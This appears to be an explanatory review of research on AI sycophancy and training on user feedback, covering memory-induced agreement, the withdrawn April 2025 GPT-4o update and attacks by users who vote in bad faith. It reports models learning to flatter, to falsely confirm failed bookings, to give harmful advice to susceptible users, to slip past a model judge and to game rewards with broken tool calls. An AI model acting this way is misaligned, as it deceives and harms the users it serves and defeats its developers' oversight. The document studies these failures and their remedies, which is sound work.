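The best protection against a bias is to keep some uncertainty about the person's reliability. Suppose the agent allows a 5% chance that the reader always picks the longer answer, regardless of what he wants. Three choices of the longer answer then give odds of about 15 to 1 that he wants long answers, instead of 729 to 1 without that allowance. After ten such choices, the odds fall to about 8 to 1, because a reader who merely prefers long answers would probably have slipped once by then, so a perfect record makes the bias more likely. An agent that reasons this way has good reason to ask about two answers of equal length. However, it must already include the bias among the possibilities it considers.

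Some mistakes will get past all of these measures, so it helps if they are easy to undo. T-POP never changes the language model, so deleting the reward model restores the original behaviour. Deleting a single choice and refitting the reward model removes that choice's influence. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and more comparisons of the same kind may not reveal it. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot had a faulty reward model that was still correct on 97.6% of such comparisons. Watching the robot try to feed someone in simulation would have revealed the fault.

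## Assistants that remember their users and agree with them too much

An agent can learn a user's tastes correctly and then apply them to questions that taste shouldn't settle. For example, a user who likes warm, encouraging replies may ask whether he treated a friend badly, and the honest answer may be yes. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user in a way that makes the answer less accurate or works against the user's interests. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants become more sycophantic once they know something about the user.

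### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues recruited US college students who already used language models regularly, balancing the group by gender and political views. The 38 students who completed the study spent two weeks asking their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini. They averaged 90 requests each, on topics such as budgeting, coursework, cooking and health.

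The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it suggested no wrongdoing. GPT-4o judged the answers by this rule and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered the dilemmas with no context, after an unrelated conversation, after a participant's conversation, and with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from that conversation. The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

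| Model | No context | Unrelated conversation | Participant's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 | +2.1 | +32.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3 |

GPT-5.1's two increases, Llama's change with the memory profile and Claude's two changes with conversations are not statistically significant. GPT-5.1 may still be affected, because its increase with memory profiles was a significant 5.8 points in a second analysis that pooled all the contexts. Llama's figures for conversations are less reliable than the others because it answered with gibberish after many of them, and the researchers had to exclude those answers.

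The memory profiles had the largest effect on three of the five models, but unlike the conversations, they came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which could account for much of the difference. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, an unrelated conversation raised sycophancy about as much as the participant's own, so part of the effect doesn't depend on information about the user.

The rates without context are harder to interpret because ChatGPT had rewritten the dilemmas to remove personal details, some of which may have influenced the forum's verdict. In one scenario, a narrator asks a friend to wear a hairnet after finding her hair in the food, and a sensible person might well think this was fine. This affects the changes in the table less, since every context used the same dilemmas.

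Jain and colleagues also measured whether models mirrored participants' political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to the participant's conversation. Participants rated how close each explanation came to their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Access to the conversation made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could infer the participant's views. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini when the model inferred the participant's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing.

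Participants gave the two explanations different ratings 48% of the time. Context may not account for all of these differences, because a model asked the same question twice may choose a different policy to explain. One participant saw an explanation of voter identification beside one of paper ballots. Comparing ratings of two explanations written without context would have shown how much of the 48% was due to chance.

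### Memories that leave out the correction

Systems such as TAHI condense a user's sessions into notes, which loses information. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that the lost information often includes the assistant's corrections.

Their benchmark, MIST, starts from 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, language models simulate a short conversation in which a user states a mistaken belief, an assistant kindly corrects it, and the user holds on to it. A model then answers the question, given either the whole conversation or notes that a commercial memory system extracted from it. The table shows how often models that had answered the moral questions correctly without any context switched to the answer that the user's belief implied.

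| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect was much smaller on science and medicine. GPT-5.2 went from 1.5% with the conversation to between 2.8% and 4.3% with notes, and MiniMax did slightly better with MemOS than with the conversation. The worst result there was 14.4%, for Qwen with Mem0.

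Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes (47 tokens) per moral conversation, mostly about what the user had said. Its rate was therefore almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's belief (43.7%) or firmly challenged it (42.1%). With Zep, which seems to keep more of what the assistant said, a challenge reduced the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, presumably because the notes recorded the admission.

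Bensal and colleagues conclude that extraction is the main cause, but their results suggest that how a system presents its notes also matters. The rate was 12.6% when the model received the whole conversation under a minimal prompt, 21.4% when the conversation came under the prompt that normally introduces memories, and 31.2% when extracted notes came under that same memory prompt. When "the user believes X" appears in a list of memories, a model may treat X as the standard the user wants it to apply.

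The researchers tested three remedies on Mem0, with GPT-5.2 generating the answers. They also tested each one on LoCoMo, a test of recalling facts from long conversations.

| Version | Sycophancy on moral questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes that also draw on the assistant's messages | 20.3% | 75.2% |
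| Prose summary of both sides instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as ordinary notes, so a memory can be brief without losing the correction. Neither of the two better remedies is ready for use. When Mem0 drew on the assistant's messages, it often recorded the correction as part of the user's own view, and the summaries could not account for a later change of mind.

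### Profiles of the right person and the wrong one

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at what a profile has to contain to increase sycophancy. They generated 3,298 messages, each aimed at one of 953 invented people and each making a claim. Unlike Jain and colleagues' grading, theirs takes into account whether the claim is valid, and counts agreement against the model only if the claim called for correction.

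Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. A profile of someone else made little difference. The increase appeared in every model, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile and conversation together raised inappropriate agreement by only 2.4 points compared with no context.

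The study conflicts with Jain and colleagues' results in two places. A long unrelated conversation lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points on average, but in Jain and colleagues' work it had raised sycophancy in three of five models. The two studies used different models and conversations, and GPT-5.1 had also become less sycophantic after unrelated text, so there may be no general rule for how conversation length affects sycophancy.

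The studies also conflict on whether it matters what the model knows about the user. For the two models that Jain and colleagues could check, a better understanding of a participant's personality was not associated with significantly more agreement. In the newer study, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, it mattered a great deal whether the profile matched the message. This is probably because they wrote each message for a particular invented person, whereas the hairnet dilemma had no connection with the student whose conversation came before it. Even conversations with the wrong invented person raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, which suggests that social content has some effect of its own.

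### What a liked answer leaves open

OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. A common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and training on their choices teaches the model to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this explanation against three large collections of human comparisons and found weak support for it.

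In Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values. It was often largest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

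Even choices that reward only justified agreement can mislead a model. If users are usually right in the training data, the better answer usually agrees with them, and the model may learn to favor agreement itself. The feeding robot in Tien and colleagues' experiments made the same kind of mistake when it learned to move the spoon backwards.

The problem is worse with few judgements. Suppose that three weeks in a row, the manager chooses a draft that is short, accurate, and says her sales campaign is working. The rejected drafts are long, wrong, and doubtful about the campaign. She may care about length, accuracy or good news. All three explanations predict the same choices, so an assistant that started by treating them as equally likely still gives each a probability of one third.

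In the fourth week the campaign fails. The assistant writes two short drafts, one that reports the failure and one that hides it, and she picks the accurate one. If her choices match her preference 80% of the time, the likelihood of this choice is 0.8 if she cares about accuracy, 0.2 if she cares about good news, and 0.5 if she cares only about length, since the drafts are equally short. The probability that she wants accuracy rises to 0.8/1.5, or 53%.

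Her choice is informative only because she already knows how the campaign went. If she had been relying on the report to find out, she might well have picked the pleasant draft and believed it. Her approval is good evidence about how long her reports should be, because she is the authority on that, but poor evidence about sales figures she hasn't seen.

Automated judges can also confuse support with agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, and some of the rules rewarded answers that "validate their views". They trained a small Llama model on rules for 20 such values, and its rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9%, compared with 36.9% after training on rules that favoured the opposite values. They had picked those 20 values because they expected them to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values produced differences in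 both directions.

### One remembered fact, two kinds of reply

An assistant might remember that a user put her savings into a bakery and is anxious about it. She sends it her first quarter's accounts, with 30,000 in sales, 36,000 in costs and 18,000 left in the bank, and asks if the business is on track. At a loss of 6,000 a quarter, her money will run out in nine months.

An assistant with no memory might say that in two sentences. One that remembers her anxiety could say it more gently, acknowledge how much she has at stake, and then move on to which costs she could cut. It should still mention the loss and the nine months. A reply that praises her courage and calls early losses part of the journey would probably please her more but leave out what she needs to know.

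The assistant might also remember that she is due to receive a grant of 20,000. This should change the content of its answer, because with 38,000 she can keep going for about 19 months. The assistant should use the grant to assess the bakery and her anxiety to decide how to talk to her. A memory system that stores both as notes about the user doesn't help the model tell them apart.

### Answering first and personalising afterwards

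Style preferences unrelated to opinions can also reduce accuracy. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, gave 14 models multiple-choice questions together with a relevant preference, such as a liking for concise answers. They measured how often a model failed questions it had answered correctly without the preference. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B failed about 5% of these questions, and Mistral 7B failed 26%. In some cases the preference disrupted the model's reasoning.

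These figures overstate the harm. The program looked for the letter of the chosen option, and personalised answers omitted the letter more often, so some of the answers marked wrong were only in the wrong format. Some answers also changed from wrong to right. GPT-4.1 gained at least three correct answers for every five it lost, judging from the overall variation that Okite and colleagues report.

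Their remedy, Pref-Aligner, fits the baker's case well. One model answers the question without access to the user's preferences, and a second lightly edits the answer to suit them. With Llama 70B, this cut the rate of newly wrong answers from 5.6% to 1.1%. Prompting the model to reason step by step or criticise its own answer did not clearly help. But if the first model has no access to memories, its answer can't take the grant into account. The system would have to give it the facts relevant to the question and withhold the rest.

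*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that current systems are bad at this kind of sorting. The benchmark has 1,700 questions for 20 users and scores three faults: bringing up personal details that don't belong, giving similar answers to different questions, and sycophancy. In one example, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between two internet protocols, and the answer should not mention cooking.

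Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26 to 61%, depending on the model and the memory system. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a model without memory can't bring up details it doesn't have. The sycophancy questions, just under a quarter of the total, are more informative. When users got facts wrong, GPT-4o mini's score for resisting the error fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to 44 with Mem0, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to 61.

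Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieve notes even when none are relevant, and that models give the retrieved notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering notes by topic wouldn't be enough, because some of the questions were designed to resemble a user's interests without calling for personal information. The notes retrieved for these questions were similar to them in meaning but still misled the models.

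The studies disagree about whether reducing sycophancy also reduces recall. When Hu and colleagues filtered or compressed notes after retrieval, the methods that helped most, by up to 20%, often reduced recall, by as much as 8.5%. Methods that didn't affect recall improved the scores by at most 6.7%. Bensal and colleagues' summaries reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds and slightly improved recall. The studies used different benchmarks, and their remedies act at different stages. A filter applied after retrieval can remove a misleading note but can't restore a correction that the system never stored.

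### What an assistant should adapt to

Gârbacea argues that training one assistant for everybody, which might seem a good response to sycophancy, would not make the assistant neutral. It would follow the majority, as in Poddar and colleagues' example, so someone with minority preferences on directness, formality and level of detail would get a model that suits them on none of these. Gârbacea also argues that personalisation respects people's right to define their own values, and cites 2023 work by Kirk and others on the benefits, risks and bounds of personalised models.

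Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can confine people to views they already hold, keep their values from changing, and make them easier to manipulate. Gârbacea proposes letting assistants adapt within limits, with the same safety rules for everyone.

Jain and colleagues are more worried about the mirroring itself. They point out that therapy is valuable largely because it exposes people to other perspectives, and that political explanations written to suit the reader could deepen polarisation. They think an assistant should recognise a user's politics but also introduce other views where appropriate. They also suggest showing users which memories shaped an answer and letting them turn personalisation down, though they did not test either idea.

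The two sides agree about tone and level of detail. The harder cases are preferences that seem to be about style but also affect what the answer claims. Gârbacea considers a preference for confident assertions as legitimate as a preference for answers that admit uncertainty. That seems right when the evidence is strong. But if a treatment works for about half of patients, a confident promise that it will work is false, regardless of what the user prefers. The assistant can drop the hedging phrases, but it still has to give the success rate.

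Political and moral questions are harder because they may have no agreed answer for the assistant to defend. Gârbacea is right that averaging people's values imposes a value system of its own. But moral and political arguments usually depend on facts too, and an assistant can state those accurately to every user while letting each user weigh them differently.

Bounds that cover only safety would not be enough for this. An encouraging reply to the baker would pass any ordinary safety rule because it contains nothing dangerous or offensive, but nine months later she would be out of money.

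## Training on users' approval: manipulation in simulation and a withdrawn ChatGPT update

The baker might well have given a thumbs-up to a reply that praised her courage and left out the nine months. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to write more replies like that one. Feedback is gameable when an agent can improve it by influencing the person who gives it, without doing the task better. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on gameable feedback from simulated users to see what the models would learn.

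### How approval became the reward

Williams and colleagues built four settings:

- In therapy talk, a user describes a problem such as gambling or drug use, and often hopes for permission to carry on.
- In booking assistance, a user wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see this.
- In action advice, a user asks whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and may then do it before rating the assistant again.
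- In political questions, the wording of the question shows what the user thinks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that the model in training never met the same one twice. In the main experiments that model was Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Williams and colleagues repeated three steps until the users' satisfaction stopped rising:

1. The model talks with simulated users for one or two turns.
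2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability that this second model assigns to each number. If it assigns 70% to an 8 and 30% to a 6, the reward is 7.4.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The model trains on both with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer, whereas DPO needs pairs.

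### From flattery to deception

The original Llama rarely gave harmful replies, though it already often agreed with users' political views. A few rounds of training changed its behaviour. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

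In booking assistance, the model told users that a failed booking had gone through, or talked them out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In action advice, it left out the drawbacks of the risky choice, and users then made that choice much more often. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after this training. All these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

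Some of the results depend on unrealistic features of the simulation. Real booking tools usually work, and unlike the simulated users in action advice, people who try something dangerous don't always enjoy it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points and claim only that such behaviour can emerge. The false confirmations seem the most likely to carry over to real products, because even users who aren't gullible may thank the assistant for a booking that doesn't exist if they can't see the error.

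### Targeting the susceptible few

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction presumably don't reward it for encouraging the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy talk simulation with fewer gameable users, down to 2% of the total. These users' profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people. Even at 2%, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users while treating everyone else properly.

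Researchers trained a model on simulated users, 10% of whom were gameable, then tested it on two versions of the same man, who was three days off methamphetamine and struggling to stay awake at work. The model recommended a small dose to the version who depended on the chatbot, but urged the version who was open to other ways of managing stress to stay clean.

A simple calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.6 with every user, while a manipulative reply scores 0.9 with the susceptible 2% and 0.1 with the rest.

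| Policy | Score with the 2% | Score with the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Manipulates only the susceptible | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.606 |

Targeting adds only 0.006 to the average score, but training reinforces even a small gain wherever the model can tell the two groups apart. If the scores are the chances of a thumbs-up, a developer would need about 50,000 ratings of each version to detect the difference, and the manipulative version would look better.

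Selecting the highest-rated conversations can also give a small group of users more influence than its size would give it in an average. If the 2% of users who are susceptible gave the highest ratings, and training ranked everyone's conversations together, they could supply almost a third of the thumbs-up examples.

The model doesn't have to be certain about a user. If q is the probability that the user is susceptible, manipulation has the higher expected score when

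$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) > 0.6, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > 0.625$$

For a stranger, q is 2%. A cue that is ten times as common among susceptible users as among others raises it to 17%, and a second, independent cue of the same strength raises it to 67%, which is enough.

This suggests, though only by inference, that the skill behind few-shot adaptation also makes it easier to target users who are easily influenced. A model that can learn from two or three choices that a reader likes short reports might also be able to identify a suggestible user from a few remarks.

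Williams and colleagues varied the cues that distinguished gameable users, who made up half of the total, but did not compare models that differ in this skill. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users' profiles mentioned red objects and the others' mentioned blue ones. The model learned to use this cue faster than it had learned to respond to signs of gullibility. In another, all users opened with the same messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the later conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Because q starts at 50%, even a weak cue raises it past 62.5%, which may explain some of the mistakes.

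### Why further safety training and model judges fell short

Williams and colleagues added standard safety data to every round of training. Even when this data made up three quarters of the total, it only slightly reduced the harm in therapy conversations. This is probably because the safety data included few gameable users, so the model could learn to behave well in general and still respond differently to them.

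The extra training improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. Those tests had barely detected a problem before the extra training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model trained on users' approval scored the same as the original.

Model judges worked somewhat better. Before each round of training, GPT-4o mini read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful. It caught most of the harmful conversations in therapy talk and political questions, but the borderline ones that remained still taught the model being trained harmful behaviour.

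In booking assistance, the judge had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. The judge stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

The scores in the table help explain why removing bad examples isn't enough. If the judge catches a fraction d of the manipulative replies to susceptible users, and each one it catches scores zero, manipulation averages 0.9(1 − d). This is less than the score for honesty once the judge catches more than a third of them. But if the system only discards the replies the judge catches, the ones it misses still score 0.9. Even with penalties, training will favour whatever kind of manipulation the judge misses. Williams and colleagues also tried using the rejected replies as negative examples, but this was not clearly better than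 discarding them.

Having the model reason in writing before it answered almost never stopped the harmful advice. In its reasoning, the model usually presented the advice as good for the user.

### What later studies confirmed

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a milder version of the problem in two newer small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. They scored each model on five measures of harmful content, and nine of the ten scores got worse, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

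The share of Qwen's social media posts containing false claims rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, the largest relative increase at 189%. For Llama, the share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's 56% of the time, so the gains in persuasion extended beyond simulated customers.

Training on real users' feedback has produced less harmful kinds of gaming. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained on "love" reactions, which people tend to leave at the end of a conversation. The most heavily trained version said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7% before, sometimes for no reason.

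Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on signals from live users. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which carried no penalty.

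There is also evidence that real users approve of some risky conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Where the distortion seemed to have happened, the share was above average for beliefs but well below it for value judgements and actions. This may be because people can regret something they did, but don't notice that they have come to believe something false.

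Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether newer models will exploit vulnerable people when a company gives them a reason to. They gave 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers towards an option the model would not otherwise recommend. One airline customer said money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. A model instructed to promote the voucher recommended it and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

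Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money trouble in this way. GPT-6.1-sol was the only model that rarely followed the hidden instructions, pushing the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. The experiment tested whether models would follow instructions, so it shows that many recent models can target vulnerable people, but not that training on ratings would teach them to.

None of these studies shows a model learning from real users' ratings to single out susceptible users. The evidence for such targeting still comes from simulations with 2024 models.

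### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the updated model was so eager to please users that it fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the combination of reward signals OpenAI uses in training. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which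 had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weight can make training favour flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 30%, the honest reply has the higher combined score, 0.71 against 0.69. At 35%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.705 against 0.695, although the main signal still has 65% of the weight.

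OpenAI says that users' ratings probably amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. It has published no measurements that separate the effects of the changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The model had been trained partly on users' approval, so their approval before the release was unlikely to reveal a bias that this training had introduced.

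OpenAI pooled the feedback from many users and used it to change a single model for all of them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The update was therefore not few-shot adaptation to one person, and neither account describes any targeting of susceptible users.

OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before release and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when trials with users look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testers and long-term satisfaction. It promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities and a way for users to steer the model with feedback during a conversation. This would give users more control, but it could also produce an assistant that agrees with each user in a different way.

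### When the agent changes what a person wants

Williams and colleagues' model mostly exploited preferences that users already had, but an agent can also change users' preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which request to follow, and the decision is harder if its own soothing remarks about her health changed her mind.

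Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The agent's action a then affects both the state of the world, s, and the next state of mind:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

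T is the probability of what happens next, and U is the total reward the agent tries to maximise over H steps. But U has no definite value until someone chooses which θ to score with.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. He scores the first one −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one +100. If each theory is scored by Bob's views at the time, converting him brings the system's total score above zero from the third step. If every theory is scored by his original views, the system leaves him alone. But if Bob had started as a believer, scoring by his original views would make the system keep him one, and convert him back if he ever changed his mind.

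Following a person's original wishes can also make them unhappy. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An agent that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he is unhappy at every step.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose scores should count:

| Whose scores count | Why the answer fails |
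|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please, as with Bob. |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in one step. |
| The person at the start | It can lock in old preferences or make Derek miserable. |
| The person as he would have become without the agent | The agent can't help him develop any better than that, and it can still harm Derek. |
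| The person at each moment, if the agent leaves the development of his preferences unchanged | Often the agent can do little or nothing. |
| The person now, with no thought for the future | Clickbait still pays, because its cost in lost trust comes later. |
| One version chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person into someone else. |
| Every version, none of which may be worse off than without the agent | Often only doing nothing qualifies. |

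Systems that recommend videos or articles by counting clicks resemble the first row. Carroll and colleagues place standard RLHF closest to the second row, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

The last row is their own proposal. It rules out showing Bob conspiracy theories, because his original self objects, and leaves only inaction. Inaction also satisfies the rule when every version of the person would welcome some help, so they add that the agent should not choose an option if another permitted option is better for one version and no worse for the others.

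The examples are tiny, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly what every version of the person wants, which strengthens their conclusion because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. The scores alone can't determine which influence is acceptable. If the same scores described piano lessons that Bob dreaded at first and came to love, rather than conspiracy theories, many people would approve of the influence.

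Such changes are hard to see in a small sample of recent judgements. If the manager has read flattering reports for a year and now picks the flattering draft, her choice looks the same as if she had always liked flattery. Keeping her early choices would let the assistant notice the change, but it still wouldn't know whether she had changed on her own.

### Using approval with limits

User feedback is still worth learning from because it is free and plentiful, and it comes from the people the assistant is supposed to help. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real use reveals problems its tests miss. Cursor treats each attempt by its model to game the reward as a bug report.

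A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. But annotators can't tell whether an answer helped a particular user, and they can be misled too. Williams and colleagues advise against training on user feedback at all, though they expect companies to continue because it is profitable.

One safeguard is to reward approval only when an answer also meets a minimum standard of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests requiring a high score for helpfulness. In the example with invented numbers, a minimum of 0.7 on the main signal would rule out the flattering reply, however much users liked it. This works only if the main signal gives flattering replies low scores.

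Checking outcomes helps where they can be verified. For example, a program can compare what the assistant told a user with the booking system's records, which would catch a false confirmation but not an attempt to discourage someone from travelling. Asking for ratings later would give the baker time to see how her business did. The ratings of Claude suggest that this would help less with false beliefs, because people may still hold them when they give the later rating.

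Averages are unlikely to reveal harm to a small group, so Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data. Developers could also give a model the same request with different user profiles, as the researchers did with the man who was trying to stay off methamphetamine. Advice on drugs that changes with the user's personality would be a clear warning. But developers who varied only personality would miss a model that had learned to give harmful advice based on some other trait, such as owning red football boots.

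## Feedback given in bad faith

In Williams and colleagues' simulations, agents learned to manipulate their users. A user can also manipulate an agent by praising, correcting or voting on its outputs to make it behave in ways that its operator or other users would reject.

An early public example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a promise on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), a group of users coordinated an attack on Tay within 24 hours. Tay posted offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting such messages and ended up producing its own. Microsoft's apology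 doesn't explain the vulnerability, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned and how much it only repeated.

### Votes that changed a shared model

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with only an ordinary chatbot user's access. He could send requests and give the replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but he couldn't write the replies or edit the training data. By rewarding chosen falsehoods when the model produced them, he tried to change what it would later tell other users.

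The researchers simulated the attacker's votes and mixed them with ordinary feedback from a public dataset. They trained Zephyr 7B, a small open model, on the mixture with KTO, the method Williams and colleagues used. They then paired the attacker's answer to each test question with a sound one and recorded how often the model gave the attacker's answer the higher probability.

| Attacker's aim | Attacker's votes | Ordinary votes | Without the attack | With the attack |
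|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model describe invented animals as real | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| Spread false financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| Spread false financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Make the model write insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The model had two answers to choose from, so guessing would score 50%. The 65% for the invented animals is therefore a large change from 5% but only a modest preference for the false answer. These percentages also don't measure how often the model would state the falsehood without being offered it.

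Hilel and colleagues say that a few hundred votes were enough to shift the model towards insecure code, but the result they report used 2,000 votes, or 40% of all the feedback. Their other tests covered two invented animals and four false headlines. They call the effect persistent because it appeared in conversations without the attacker's prompts, but they tested the model straight after training, so it is unknown how long the falsehoods would last through later updates. They also acknowledge that companies may already filter out such votes.

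### Why large numbers don't always protect

A single vote moves an approval rating by a hundredth of a percentage point when there are ten thousand votes, and by ten points when there are ten. After the manager in the first section made three choices, her assistant put the odds that she prefers concise reports at 64 to 1. If a colleague then used her account to pick the long draft three times, the odds would return to even, and a fourth vote would make them 4 to 1 for detail. If she had already made a hundred choices herself, 80 of them for short drafts, the same four votes would have almost no effect.

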